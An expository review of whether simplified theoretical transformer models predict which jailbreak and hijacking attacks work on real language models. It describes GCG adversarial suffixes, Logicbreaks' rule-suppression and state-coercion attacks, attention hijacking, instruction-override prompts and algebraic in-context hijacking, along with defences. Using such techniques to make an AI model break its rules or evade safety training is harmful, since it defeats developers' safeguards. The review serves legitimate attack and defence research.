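# Can toy formal models of transformers predict which attacks will work on real language models?

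## Toy models, attacks and what counts as a prediction

A toy formal model of a transformer is a simplified version of the neural network behind modern chatbots, small enough that researchers can prove theorems about it or work out what every part does. Several groups have used such models to study attacks, which are inputs or changes to training chosen to make a language model behave against its developer's or user's intentions. They hope that weaknesses they derive on paper will also appear in real systems. Judging whether they do takes some knowledge of how transformers work and close attention to what a theory claims and which models it has been tested on.

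### Transformers and their training

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Most leading models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention step, which mixes information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. The model computes the probabilities from the last layer's output, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

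Attention matters most for what follows, because several of the toy models consist of little else. For each position, the model gives the tokens up to that point a score, roughly a measure of their relevance. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights: it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them. The weights are therefore positive and add up to one. That makes attention a budget, in which one token can gain only what others lose. (The plain word "weights" usually refers to something else, the parameters of the network, which training sets and which stay fixed while people use the model.)

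Developers set the parameters in stages. In pre-training, a model learns from billions or trillions of examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen material. Safety training is fine-tuning that aims to make the model refuse harmful requests, usually by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer. Developers may add adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly.

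A trained model can also learn a task from its prompt alone, with no change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists four English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fifth English word, the model will usually give the French for the fifth. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) study a numerical version. The prompt lists pairs of inputs and outputs that follow one hidden linear rule, and the model must supply the output for a new input. For part of their work they also remove the softmax, which leaves linear self-attention and makes the trained model solvable on paper.

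### Attacks and success rates

Anwar and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from hijacking attacks by the attacker's goal. A jailbreak succeeds if the model produces any unsafe content that its developers trained it to refuse. A hijacking attack succeeds only if the model produces the specific output the attacker chose, which may be harmless in itself, such as a wrong number. If that output is unsafe, the attack is both. The difference matters to theorists because most toy models contain nothing that corresponds to harmful content, and proving something about a number is much easier.

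Early jailbreaks took human ingenuity. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated the work with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses a model's gradients to search for an adversarial suffix. This is a string appended to a prompt to maximize the probability of an affirmative reply where the model would otherwise refuse. Suffixes built against Vicuna, an open model, also worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. This effect, called transfer, offers some hope that studying one model can help us learn about another. But Vicuna's training data included outputs from ChatGPT, which Zou and colleagues suggest may explain why transfer to the GPT models went best. Toy models have no such connection to the models they are meant to explain, so the result is less encouraging for them.

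Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of attempts or test prompts on which it achieves its goal. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use the term "judge" for whatever decides, yes or no, whether each response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases to match or another language model. The paper likens careless comparison of success rates to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

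An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages that are rare in training data, using 150 combinations of request and model. The success rate was 96.0% when the judge checked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers also reviewed 50 of the responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help an attacker.

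An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewords the request led one that wraps it in fiction by 32 percentage points on Vicuna. It trailed by 50 points when they allowed both attacks five responses and narrowed the rewording search. Whether a theory ranks those two attacks correctly could therefore depend on these settings.

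### Why anyone studies toys

Nobody can analyse a real model exactly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood" and that mathematical proofs of safety do not yet scale to large ones. Developers also cannot test every possible attack. One initiative crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and every new model would in principle have to be tested against all of them, as well as any that attackers devise later. Developers can train only against failures they have examples of, so their defences usually lag behind new attacks. A theory that identified a class of attacks before anyone used it would be very useful to them.

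In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon (2026) makes a broader case for simplification. Solvable idealised settings are among the five bodies of work that Simon says point towards such a theory, because they give intuition about how realistic systems learn. An idealisation helps only if what it leaves out does not affect the answer, and with attacks that is hard to know beforehand. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compares the predictions of seven theoretical frameworks with the performance of small transformers and frontier language models on ordinary tasks. The predictions tended to fail where performance depended on a feature that the theory omitted.

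### Four grades of prediction

Theories of attacks claim very different amounts, as an invented toy model can show. Suppose that a library's chatbot has an instruction to reply only in English, and that its whole behaviour comes down to one attention step. The instruction is a single token with score s. A user adds n tokens of irrelevant filler, each with score 0. Since e⁰ is 1, softmax gives the instruction an attention weight of eˢ / (eˢ + n). Suppose, finally, that the chatbot obeys with a probability equal to that weight. The model then yields a prediction of each grade:

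- An existence prediction states that some attack of a given kind works. Here, enough filler will make the chatbot break its instruction, because the weight falls towards zero as n grows.
- A mechanism prediction states how the attack works inside the model. The filler draws attention away from the instruction, and anyone who measured the attention weights would see the instruction's share shrink.
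- A ranking prediction states which attacks work better. A filler token with score 1 adds about 2.7 times as much to the sum as one with score 0, so filler that attracts higher scores should win at equal length.
- A quantity prediction states how often an attack succeeds. With s = 3, 20 tokens of filler should make the chatbot fail half the time, and 200 tokens about 91% of the time.

An existence result can be true but of no practical interest. If the necessary n exceeds the longest prompt that the chatbot accepts, the attack cannot be carried out. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), a study of two-layer transformers on small synthetic tasks, acknowledges a similar limit. It describes its result as "proof of possibility, not performance" and does not extrapolate it directly to large language models.

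A theory can also predict a failure correctly but be wrong about its cause. Several theories imply that transformers will struggle with Parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an odd number of ones, because of limits on what the architecture can express. Transformers do struggle with it, but in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* they failed to fit even their training data, which points to a difficulty in training rather than a limit on what they can express. A remedy based on these theories would have addressed the wrong problem.

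### Four steps from paper to product

Whatever its grade, a claim about real models has to survive on successively more realistic ones.

1. A hand-built model, whose parameters the researcher has set by calculation. Here the claim can be a theorem.
2. A small model that has learned the toy task from data. Training may arrive at different parameters from the researcher's, and so at different weaknesses.
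3. A small or mid-sized language model, such as GPT-2 or a Llama model with a few billion parameters. The input is now text, and an attack that the theorist wrote down as freely chosen numbers needs a counterpart in a fixed vocabulary of tokens.
4. A deployed model, of the kind behind commercial chatbots. It is usually larger, has had more safety training, and may sit behind filters on inputs and outputs that no toy model contains.

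Generalizing from a small task-specific model to a language model is especially questionable. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* reports that pretrained language models behave differently from small transformers trained from scratch and concludes that a theory of language models must account for their data and training as well as their architecture.

It also matters what researchers carry over from the theory to small models and then to language models. In *Logicbreaks*, Xue, Khare and colleagues (2025) started with a theoretical construction, then tested small trained models, and then language models. They attacked the small models with suffixes derived from their theory. For the language models, they mainly used GCG, a known attack that they adapted to their task, and checked whether the suffixes it found and the resulting attention patterns resembled those in the theory. They describe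 the link between the theory and language models as "only correlational".

An attack derived from a theory can fail on the larger model, and the theorist then has to explain the failure. Similarities to the theory are easier to find. Attacks and models have many measurable properties, so a researcher who looks for similarities will probably find a few, and a rival theory would imply some of them just as well. A similarity is stronger evidence if the researcher names the property before measuring it, or changes only that property and sees the attack weaken.

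### Prediction and retrodiction

People were jailbreaking chatbots before most of these theories existed, so part of the evidence is retrodiction, in which a theory explains an attack that was already known. Philosophers disagree about whether it matters that the theory came before the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought that such successes impressed mainly the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes thought that the date was irrelevant, and that predictions only look stronger because people who make them usually have independent grounds for doing so.

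A more useful test than the date is what philosophers call use-novelty. Evidence is use-novel for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it, even if everyone already knew the fact. The standard example is the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers knew about before general relativity but which, on this account, Einstein did not use to construct the theory. Similarly, if someone designs a toy model to study in-context learning and then derives a known attack from its algebra, that retrodiction counts as real evidence for the model.

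Critics quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that this makes a theory's standing depend on what its author happened to know and intend. For toy models the worry is fairly concrete, because readers can inspect the author's choices. The author decides what to leave out, which inputs to allow and what counts as a failure, and an author who has already seen the attack can choose simplifications that produce it. In the library example, the result depended almost entirely on the assumption that obedience equals attention weight, and nothing about chatbots required that assumption. An author who adopted it after watching long prompts defeat a chatbot would have explained rather little.

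### The eight cases

Eight lines of work have tried to get from a toy model to a claim about real attacks. Xue and colleagues treat rule-following as logical inference and ask whether what breaks their hand-built reasoner also breaks a language model. Anwar and colleagues use regression tasks and ask whether a hijacking attack worked out for linear self-attention succeeds against standard transformers. A third line, on the theory of adversarial training, concerns how long the attacks used in training must be to protect a model against longer ones. A fourth concerns prompts that contain many demonstrations of unwanted behaviour, and how the number of demonstrations affects the model's compliance. A fifth uses a toy account of factual recall and aims to identify the contexts that pull a model away from a fact it has learned. A sixth uses artificial grammars to study what safety fine-tuning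 changes inside a model and why jailbreaks get past the change. A seventh uses modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks) and superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, to examine whether full knowledge of a small network's insides reveals the inputs that will fool it. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) borrows a model of traps from physics to describe how the success rate of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps trying variations of a prompt, rises with the number of attempts.

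## Rule-following as logic inference

Developers often give a chatbot rules in its prompt, such as to decline questions about a certain topic. Xue and colleagues treat following these rules as a logic problem. They design a one-layer transformer that solves the problem exactly and derive three attacks on it. They test models up to Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters.

### Facts, rules and correct inference

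The logic is propositional Horn logic, in which every rule has the form "if P and Q, then R". P, Q and R stand for propositions, statements that are either true or false. The paper's running example comes from the video game Minecraft, where players make items out of other items. Suppose that a player has a sheep and a log and knows four recipes:

- sheep → wool
- wool → string
- log → stick
- string and stick → fishing rod

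A standard procedure called forward chaining finds everything the player can make. It applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the results to the known facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Here the first round adds wool and stick, the second adds string, and the third adds the fishing rod. The set of known facts after each round is called the proof state.

A model follows the rules correctly if it produces the same sequence of proof states as forward chaining. Xue and colleagues prove that a sequence does so exactly when it has three properties:

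- Monotone: no fact disappears from one state to the next.
- Maximal: every rule whose conditions hold takes effect in the next state.
- Sound: every new fact comes from a rule whose conditions held.

Any mistake therefore breaks at least one of the properties, and the paper has an attack for each. Fact amnesia breaks monotonicity by making the model lose a fact it had, such as the sheep. Rule suppression breaks maximality by, for example, stopping the model from deriving string from wool, so it never derives the fishing rod. State coercion breaks soundness by making the model output whatever the attacker chooses, such as a claim that string yields grey dye, which no recipe allows. All three are hijacking attacks because the attacker wants one particular wrong answer.

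### Inference in a single layer

With n propositions, a proof state s is a list of n zeros and ones. A rule is a pair of such lists, α for its conditions and β for its results. Each rule is therefore 2n numbers long, which is the embedding size of the hand-built model. The model receives the current proof state in the same format, as a rule with no conditions, since such a rule always applies.

Attention picks out the applicable rules. The layer gives each rule the score λ(s − 1)·α, where λ is a large positive number. Each condition that is not yet true adds −λ, so the score is 0 if all the conditions hold and −λ or lower if any does not. Softmax then divides nearly all the attention equally among the applicable rules. The layer sums their results, multiplied by a constant large enough for a single rule to count, and adds the total to s.

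Forward chaining needs a logical OR at this point, because a proposition should be true if it was true before or if any applicable rule makes it true. With a sum, three rules with the same result can give 3 instead of 1. The feed-forward step corrects this by clamping values of 1/3 or less to 0 and values of 2/3 or more to 1. Xue and colleagues prove that the resulting model matches forward chaining as long as the number of rules and rounds stays below a limit that depends on the parameters.

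The attacks exploit the difference between a sum and an OR. Once one input to an OR is true, no other input can make the result false, but a negative term can lower a sum. Take the fact A and the rule A → B. The values for A and B start at 1 and 0, and the rule adds 1 to B. The attacker appends a row with the same condition, A, and the result −1 for B. Its condition holds, so it receives as much attention as the genuine rule. The total for B is then 1 − 1 = 0, and the model never derives B.

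This attack is rule suppression. For fact amnesia, the attacker appends a row with no conditions and a large negative value for a known fact. For state coercion, the row has large positive values for the facts the attacker wants and large negative values for all others.

Attention can only combine information by weighted addition, so any transformer that pools rules through attention has to approximate OR with something like this sum. The negative entries are more questionable, because genuine facts and rules in this model contain only zeros and ones, and an attacker who types text cannot enter a −1. Xue and colleagues assume that some tokens may have embeddings that act as negative values. The attacks provably exist for the hand-built model, but whether they exist for a language model depends on that assumption.

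### Attacks on trained reasoners

To see whether training leads to the same weaknesses, Xue and colleagues cut GPT-2 down to one layer with a single attention head (most transformers run several of these attention computations in parallel in each layer) and trained it to carry out three rounds of inference. Models with an embedding size of at least 2n learned to do this accurately, and smaller ones often struggled, so the hand-built model's size is realistic.

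The derived suffixes did not work on GPT-2 at first. GPT-2 has layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through the network and shrinks the large entries the attacks rely on. The researchers had left this step out of the hand-built model, a simplification that does not affect what a transformer can compute but did affect how to attack one.

They avoided the problem by repeating the hostile row many times. Fact amnesia and rule suppression then succeeded at high rates, even though the model's output had to match the attacker's intended states in all three rounds. State coercion still failed. More repetitions made the model's output more similar across the prompts that came before the suffix, but it was not the output the attacker had chosen. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up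 by some of the same researchers, reports the same failure.

Next, Xue and colleagues let an optimiser choose the numbers in the suffix freely. The resulting suffixes, only two rows long, caused fact amnesia in 99–100% of cases, rule suppression in 100% and state coercion in 57–77%, depending on the number of propositions. Trained reasoners are therefore vulnerable to state coercion, but the suffix derived from the theory does not exploit this vulnerability.

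The optimised suffixes for fact amnesia and state coercion resembled the derived ones. For fact amnesia, the entries for the targeted fact averaged 0.63–0.91 in magnitude, compared with 0.08–0.13 for the rest. For state coercion, the suffix's entries were at least ten times as large as the prompt's.

The optimised suffixes suppressed rules differently from the derived attack. The derived attack leaves the target rule with as much attention as any other applicable rule and cancels its result. The optimised suffixes reduced attention to the rule, which received a weight of 0.13–0.18 under attack and 0.25–0.29 otherwise. Xue and colleagues explain this with a further theorem. Under a mild condition on the attention parameters, an attacker can construct a row that carries the negated result and also scores higher than the target rule. Because softmax attention weights sum to one, the higher-scoring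 row reduces the target's weight. The hand-built model does not meet the condition, because its designers set the relevant block of parameters to zero, but the block can take other values without harming the model's inferences.

The paper uses the theorem to explain what the optimiser had already found for the small reasoners, so attention suppression was not a prediction there. It can still serve as a prediction for language models. The researchers' plain-language summary on DebugML gives a neater account, presenting drawing attention away from the rule as the main strategy from the outset.

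### The order reverses on GPT-2

Xue and colleagues then fine-tuned the full twelve-layer GPT-2 on English prompts about crafting. They made three versions, for prompts that take up to one, three or five rounds of inference, and each reached at least 85% accuracy. Since the suffixes now had to consist of tokens, they used GCG to find them.

| Attack | Derived suffix, one-layer reasoner | Optimised suffix, one-layer reasoner | GCG suffix, fine-tuned GPT-2 |
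|---|---|---|---|
| Fact amnesia | High when repeated | 99–100% | 14–21% |
| Rule suppression | High when repeated | 100% | 11–29% |
| State coercion | Fails | 57–77% | 100% |

The attack that worked worst on the small reasoners worked every time on GPT-2, so anyone who had used the small reasoners to decide which attack to worry about would have picked the wrong one.

However, these experiments cannot establish which attack is easier on GPT-2, because the conditions favored state coercion. According to the appendix of Xue and colleagues' paper, each state coercion suffix had to work on only one prompt. The target was always the same sentence about grey dye, the reply only had to begin with it, and the researchers tried again with a longer suffix if the search failed. For fact amnesia and rule suppression, a single suffix had to work on five prompts, and the reply had to leave out the targeted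 steps while still containing the other correct ones. If success requires only the omission, the rates rise to 37–45% for fact amnesia and 21–46% for rule suppression, but the suffix still has to work on five prompts. GCG also suits state coercion particularly well, because it was designed to force a reply to open with a given sentence.

The theory doesn't settle which attack is hardest either. Its theorems show only that each suffix works if its entries are large enough. The required size follows from the clamping rule, if each applicable row counts in full. To erase a fact, the attacker has to lower its value from 1 to 1/3. Blocking a rule that would add 1 also means lowering the value to 1/3, and creating a fact from nothing means raising the value from 0 to 2/3. Each takes a change of 2/3, and the general formulas that Guardieiro and colleagues derive give the same answer for this case.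 The toy model therefore makes all three attacks equally hard, whereas the experiments produced two opposite orders. The ranking depends on something outside the model, perhaps layer normalisation, training or the search method.

### Evidence for the mechanism

The case for real language models rests mainly on the mechanism. Xue and colleagues offer four kinds of evidence.

The first concerns how the model represents facts internally. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the final proof state from GPT-2's embeddings. The probes were accurate in the deeper layers, though less so when there were more propositions to recover. When a prompt carried an adversarial suffix, the probes tended to recover the state that the attacker wanted. This supports the assumption that a language model holds something like a list of true and false propositions, but it does not show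 how the suffix changes the list.

The second is the wording of the suffixes. The derived suffixes have large entries for the targeted propositions, and Xue and colleagues treat the names of those propositions as the equivalent in text. Successful GCG suffixes contained on average 53–57% of the key words for state coercion and 66–67% for fact amnesia. The researchers argue that this overlap is unlikely to be chance, because GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. But they had restricted the search to tokens that occur in the Minecraft data, which makes coincidences far more likely than they would be with the full vocabulary.

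Another possible explanation, which needs no logic, is that GCG picks words from its target sentence because mentioning a word in a prompt tends to make a language model more likely to use it. This explanation fits fact amnesia better than the theory does, because the derived suffix has a large negative entry for the fact to be forgotten, which is hard to equate with mentioning that fact by name. In the paper's example, however, the target sentence used to make the model skip the wool step itself begins with wool.

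To check whether the shared words mattered, the researchers replaced them all with "and". For state coercion, success fell from 100% to between 2% and 10%, so the words clearly mattered there. For fact amnesia, the headline success rates for two models were 14% and 21%, and the rates after replacement were 25% and 22%. The appendix defines the replacement rate as how often the altered suffix still induces the expected behaviour, but it does not give the denominator. If the test covered only attacks that had worked, as the paper's overlap measurement does, the replacement disabled about three quarters of them. If it covered all attacks, removing the shared words did not lower the success rate and may have raised it. Until the denominator is known, the fact amnesia result cannot be used as evidence for or against the theory.

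The third kind of evidence is attention to the suppressed rule in GPT-2. In the sixth layer, it fell from 0.95 to 0.30 on one-round prompts and from 0.88 to 0.08 on five-round prompts, and it did not rise in any layer. This fits the attention theorem, but the measurement cannot show whether the model skipped the rule because attention fell or attention fell because the model skipped the rule. For each layer, the researchers took the highest weight that any head gave to any token of the rule at any point in the reply. A model that obeys the rule writes out the corresponding step, and its attention to the rule presumably peaks as it does so. After a successful attack, that step is missing from the reply, so the peak would be missing too, whatever caused the model to skip the step.

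The fourth is a test on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with 15 hand-made prompts. Each prompt paired a harmless rule with a question it applied to. One rule told the model to answer any question about sweet potatoes by claiming to know only about regular potatoes. GCG failed on four of the five examples the researchers tried, so they used a hand-written line telling the model to disregard its instructions, which worked on all 15. Attention to the rule again fell in most layers, for example from 0.98 to 0.44 in Llama-3's sixteenth layer. The sample is tiny, and the cause is still ambiguous, since the model recites part of the rule's wording only when it obeys the rule.

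Xue and colleagues call the link to language models correlational and note that one-layer models may miss behaviour that arises with depth. Their theory also covers only rules stated in the prompt, while most of what makes a chatbot refuse harmful requests comes from safety training, which the logic model does not represent. According to the less cautious summary on DebugML, the theory-based attacks "transfer to practice", but the researchers tried the derived suffixes only on one-layer reasoners.

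### Boosting attention to instructions

Guardieiro and colleagues used the theory to build a defence. If a prompt's rules compete for attention, raising the scores of the developer's instructions should make them harder to override. Adding a constant B to a rule's score multiplies its weight by e to the power B relative to every competing row. If m instruction rules and k competing rows apply, the strength an attacker needs for fact amnesia or state coercion grows by the factor (m·eᴮ + k)/(m + k). With one instruction rule, four competing rows and B = 2, the attacker needs about 2.3 times the strength.

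The researchers tested this on the one-layer reasoner by changing only the attention scores. As expected, fact amnesia and rule suppression took more repetitions as B increased, while accuracy without an attack fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. The theory also implies that too large a boost drowns out information the model needs to answer the user.

Guardieiro and colleagues measured how well Llama-3-8B-Instruct followed instructions across 15 tasks. Boosting raised the success rate from 69% to 88% for instructions to convey an emotion, and from 86% to 92.5% for instructions to adopt a persona. It made no difference to general question answering and slightly lowered the score for avoiding toxic text. Attention to an instruction evidently influences whether a model follows it. But other researchers had already built steering methods on that idea without Horn logic, and the result does not show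 that jailbreaks work by reducing attention to instructions.

### Attention under real adversarial suffixes

Better evidence on that point comes from Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), who did not set out to test the logic model. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, they generated 1,200 GCG suffixes against Gemma 2, a small Google model, and combined them with 741 harmful requests. They repeated the main analyses on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

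They first looked for the route by which a suffix affects the reply. In a chat model, a few fixed template tokens separate the user's message from the response. When the researchers blocked attention from these tokens to the suffix, previously successful attacks almost always failed. Blocking other routes had much less effect. They then took pairs of attacks on the same request, one successful and one not, and copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. In most of the 300 pairs, the failed attack then succeeded. Because these experiments intervene on attention, they avoid the ambiguity in the Logicbreaks measurements.

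In successful attacks, the suffix dominated what the last template token received, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing. Suffixes that dominated more also tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 in one of the layers where the link was strongest. As a defence, Ben-Tov and colleagues scaled down the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's message to the template tokens. The success rate on a set of GCG attacks dropped from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on two general benchmarks fell by about two points or less.

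So the broad prediction holds for GCG, because the suffix takes over attention and the attack depends on this. But the details differ from the logic model, in which a rule in the prompt loses attention. The prompts that Ben-Tov and colleagues used needed no such rule, because the models had learned to refuse in training. Instead, the harmful request itself lost influence. One could say that the model loses the fact that the request is harmful, which would be fact amnesia. But in the hand-built model, fact amnesia works through negative entries, not a loss of attention.

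For rules that are in the prompt, two papers offer more direct support. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that removing the heads that attend most to a safety prompt hardly affects refusals, whereas diverting their attention can lead a model to comply. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), restoring attention to the system prompt, the part of the prompt that holds the developer's instructions, cut an attack's success rate from 88% to 26% on a model that takes images as well as text. Both attacks were built to redirect attention, so the results show that a jailbreak can work this way, but not that other jailbreaks do.

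The position of the adversarial tokens also matters. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) had GCG place its tokens before the request instead of after it. Prefixes did better than suffixes on Qwen2.5 (60% against 45%) but worse on Mistral (71% against 94%). With a suffix, attention in the later layers shifted to the adversarial tokens, as in earlier work. With a prefix, attention stayed mainly on the request in most layers even when the jailbreak succeeded, although the early layers gave more weight to the adversarial tokens. The logic model, however, ignores word order, so a hostile row should have the same effect, by the same means, wherever it is placed.

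Jailbreaks written by people fit the prediction least well. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes dominated the template tokens about one and a half times as strongly as other suffixes, including hand-written jailbreaks. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, studied prompts that wrap a harmful request in a role-play or similar framing. The wrappers drew the model's attention, but to the same extent whether it complied or refused. The researchers also sampled 100 replies to a single wrapped prompt from each of three models, so that only chance separated compliance from refusal. In Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, a probe could predict the outcome from the model's internal activations, but the overall distribution of attention did not explain it.

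Attention heads still contribute to these jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues reduced compliance substantially by switching off a few selected heads, although merely weakening the same heads or shifting their attention had little reliable effect. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that altering the output of a small set of heads in Llama-2-7B raised compliance with harmful requests from about zero to 84%, compared with 10% for randomly chosen heads. Both experiments changed the heads' output, whereas the attention theorem concerns which parts of the prompt they attend to. A developer who followed the theorem and monitored the share of attention going to each part of the prompt might catch many GCG suffixes, but could not tell which role-play prompts would succeed.

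## Hijacking in-context linear regression

The attacks on the logic model used negative entries that nobody can type into a chatbot, but a regression prompt consists of numbers, so an attacker can enter any values the algebra requires. Anwar and colleagues solve for an exact attack in this setting, then test it on transformers that the algebra does not cover.

### The task and the linear model

A prompt contains M examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) followed by a query q. Each xᵢ is a list of d numbers, and so is q. Each label yᵢ is w·xᵢ, the sum of the products of matching entries in xᵢ and a hidden list w. The model has to output w·q without seeing w, which changes from prompt to prompt. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) set up the version that most later work uses, with d = 20 and the entries of x, q and w drawn from a normal distribution. The best possible method for this task is least squares,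 which chooses the w that minimises the total squared error on the examples. Transformers trained on the task make very similar predictions.

To explain how they might do it, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, removed the softmax from attention. The resulting layer, linear self-attention, computes

f(E) = E + AE · (EᵀBE)/M

Here E is a table with one column per example, with xᵢ above yᵢ. The last column has q above a 0, and the model's prediction is the number that replaces this 0. A and B contain the parameters. EᵀBE gives a score for every pair of columns, and AE gives what each column passes on. Without softmax, the scores can be negative and need not add up to one, so one column's score can rise without lowering the others.

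Such a layer can carry out one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, on the examples in its prompt. Gradient descent starts from a guess and moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the guess is w = 0, that direction is the average of yᵢxᵢ over the examples. After one step of size c, the guess is w = (c/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the query is

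(c/M) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·q)

Attention produces the same sum if each example's score is xᵢ·q and each example passes on its label. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down parameters that do this. A layer they then trained from scratch matched their construction almost perfectly.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training reaches this solution, given a suitable starting point, unlimited training prompts and infinitely small training steps. For the normally distributed inputs above, c = N/(N + d + 1), where N is the number of examples in each training prompt, so long training prompts bring c close to 1. With d = 20 and N = 40, c is about 0.66, so on average the model predicts about two thirds of the correct value. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) shows that a single linear self-attention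 layer cannot do better than one step of gradient descent.

### Solving for the altered example

Each label appears in the prediction once, multiplied by a number that does not depend on any label. An attacker who may change one label can therefore treat it as the unknown in a linear equation. Suppose that the attacker wants the prediction to be t and controls the pair (x*, y*). Let S be the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ·q) over the other examples. Then

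y* = (Mt/c − S) / (x*·q)

Suppose a prompt has four examples, with x = 1, −1, 1, −1 and labels from the rule y = 2x. With c = 1 and q = 1, each example contributes 2, so the prediction is 8/4 = 2, which is correct. An attacker wants to make the model answer 10 by replacing the last pair. The other three pairs contribute 6 and the total has to be 40, so the new pair must contribute 34. Three pairs that work are (1, 34), (−1, −34), which changes only the label, and (−17, −2), which changes only x.

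Anwar and colleagues prove that, for any prompt and any target, an attacker can make the model predict the target by replacing any one example. This works with probability one at every stage of training. The attacker can keep an ordinary-looking x and choose the label, or keep the existing label, provided it isn't zero, and choose x. Either way, the attacker must know the model's parameters, the query and the rest of the prompt. Anwar and colleagues trace the weakness to the algorithm, which generalises well but cannot identify and exclude outliers.

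The altered examples would be obvious outliers. With d = 20 and 40 examples, the model divides each example's term by 61. To move the prediction by the size of a typical label, an attacker who alters a label would have to make it about 14 times its usual size. An attacker who alters x would have to make it only about three times as long as usual, because they can choose all 20 entries and point x in the same direction as the query.

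### From linear attention to GPT-2-style transformers

Anwar and colleagues then trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on the same regression task. These models have softmax, feed-forward steps and layer normalisation, but they were not trained on text. They range from 2 to 16 layers, and the largest has 12.7 million parameters, so even the models described below as "larger" are very small.

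The researchers averaged their results over 1,000 prompts and three random seeds (a seed fixes the random starting parameters and training data). They measured how far each prediction was from the correct answer and from the attacker's target. In most tests, the target was the answer that an unrelated hidden rule would give.

The derived attack worked on linear transformers trained in the ordinary way, as the theorem implies, moving their predictions almost exactly to the target. It caused large errors in the GPT-2-style models but did not hijack them, because their predictions did not reach the target at any model depth.

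A gradient search run directly on the GPT-2-style models did hijack them. Altering a single x was enough, but an attack on labels generally had to alter several, although one is enough in theory for the linear model. This difference may be partly due to limitations of the search. Anwar and colleagues ran a similar search against least squares, whose prediction is also linear in each label, so altering one label can almost always force any answer. The search still did much worse with one label than with one x. It evidently misses attacks that exist, so its failure with one label on the transformers doesn't prove that no single-label attack would work.

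The researchers also tried attacks built for one GPT-2-style model on another that differed only in its random seed. The attacks transferred well between models with three layers or with six, but transfer worsened steadily as the number of layers grew. Attacks built for the larger models also did poorly against models of other depths.

Attacks transferred poorly between transformers and least squares, especially from transformers to least squares. When the researchers altered three x values to attack least squares, some transformers gave similar predictions to it and others did not. When they attacked a transformer instead, its predictions differed much more from those of least squares. The 16-layer model behaved anomalously in all these comparisons, and the 2-layer and 12-layer models did in some.

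### Agreement on ordinary prompts

Before these tests, researchers had inferred the algorithm inside a transformer largely from its predictions on ordinary prompts. This is risky because different algorithms can make the same predictions on those prompts, as the four-example prompt shows. In the clean version, every input is 1 or −1, so one step of gradient descent and least squares both predict 2. If the attacker changes the last label to −34, both predict 10. If the attacker changes the last x to −17 instead, gradient descent still predicts 10, but least squares predicts 40/292, or about 0.14, because it divides by the sum of the squared inputs, which the large x inflates.

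The same gap appears without an attacker. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer became inaccurate when the labels came from a different distribution than the training labels, while gradient descent still worked. Zhang and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction when the input distribution shifts. Linear self-attention fails, but larger transformers with softmax handle the shift better.

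Naim (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, tested transformers on polynomials and identified two causes of such failures. Attention concentrates on a few examples, and the final normalisation makes the output level off at a finite value. The hijacking theorem states that an attacker can make the model output any number. This is impossible when the output has a ceiling, so this part of the theorem cannot carry over to GPT-2-style models. Layer normalisation also stopped the derived suffixes from working in the logic experiments, and both toy models leave it out.

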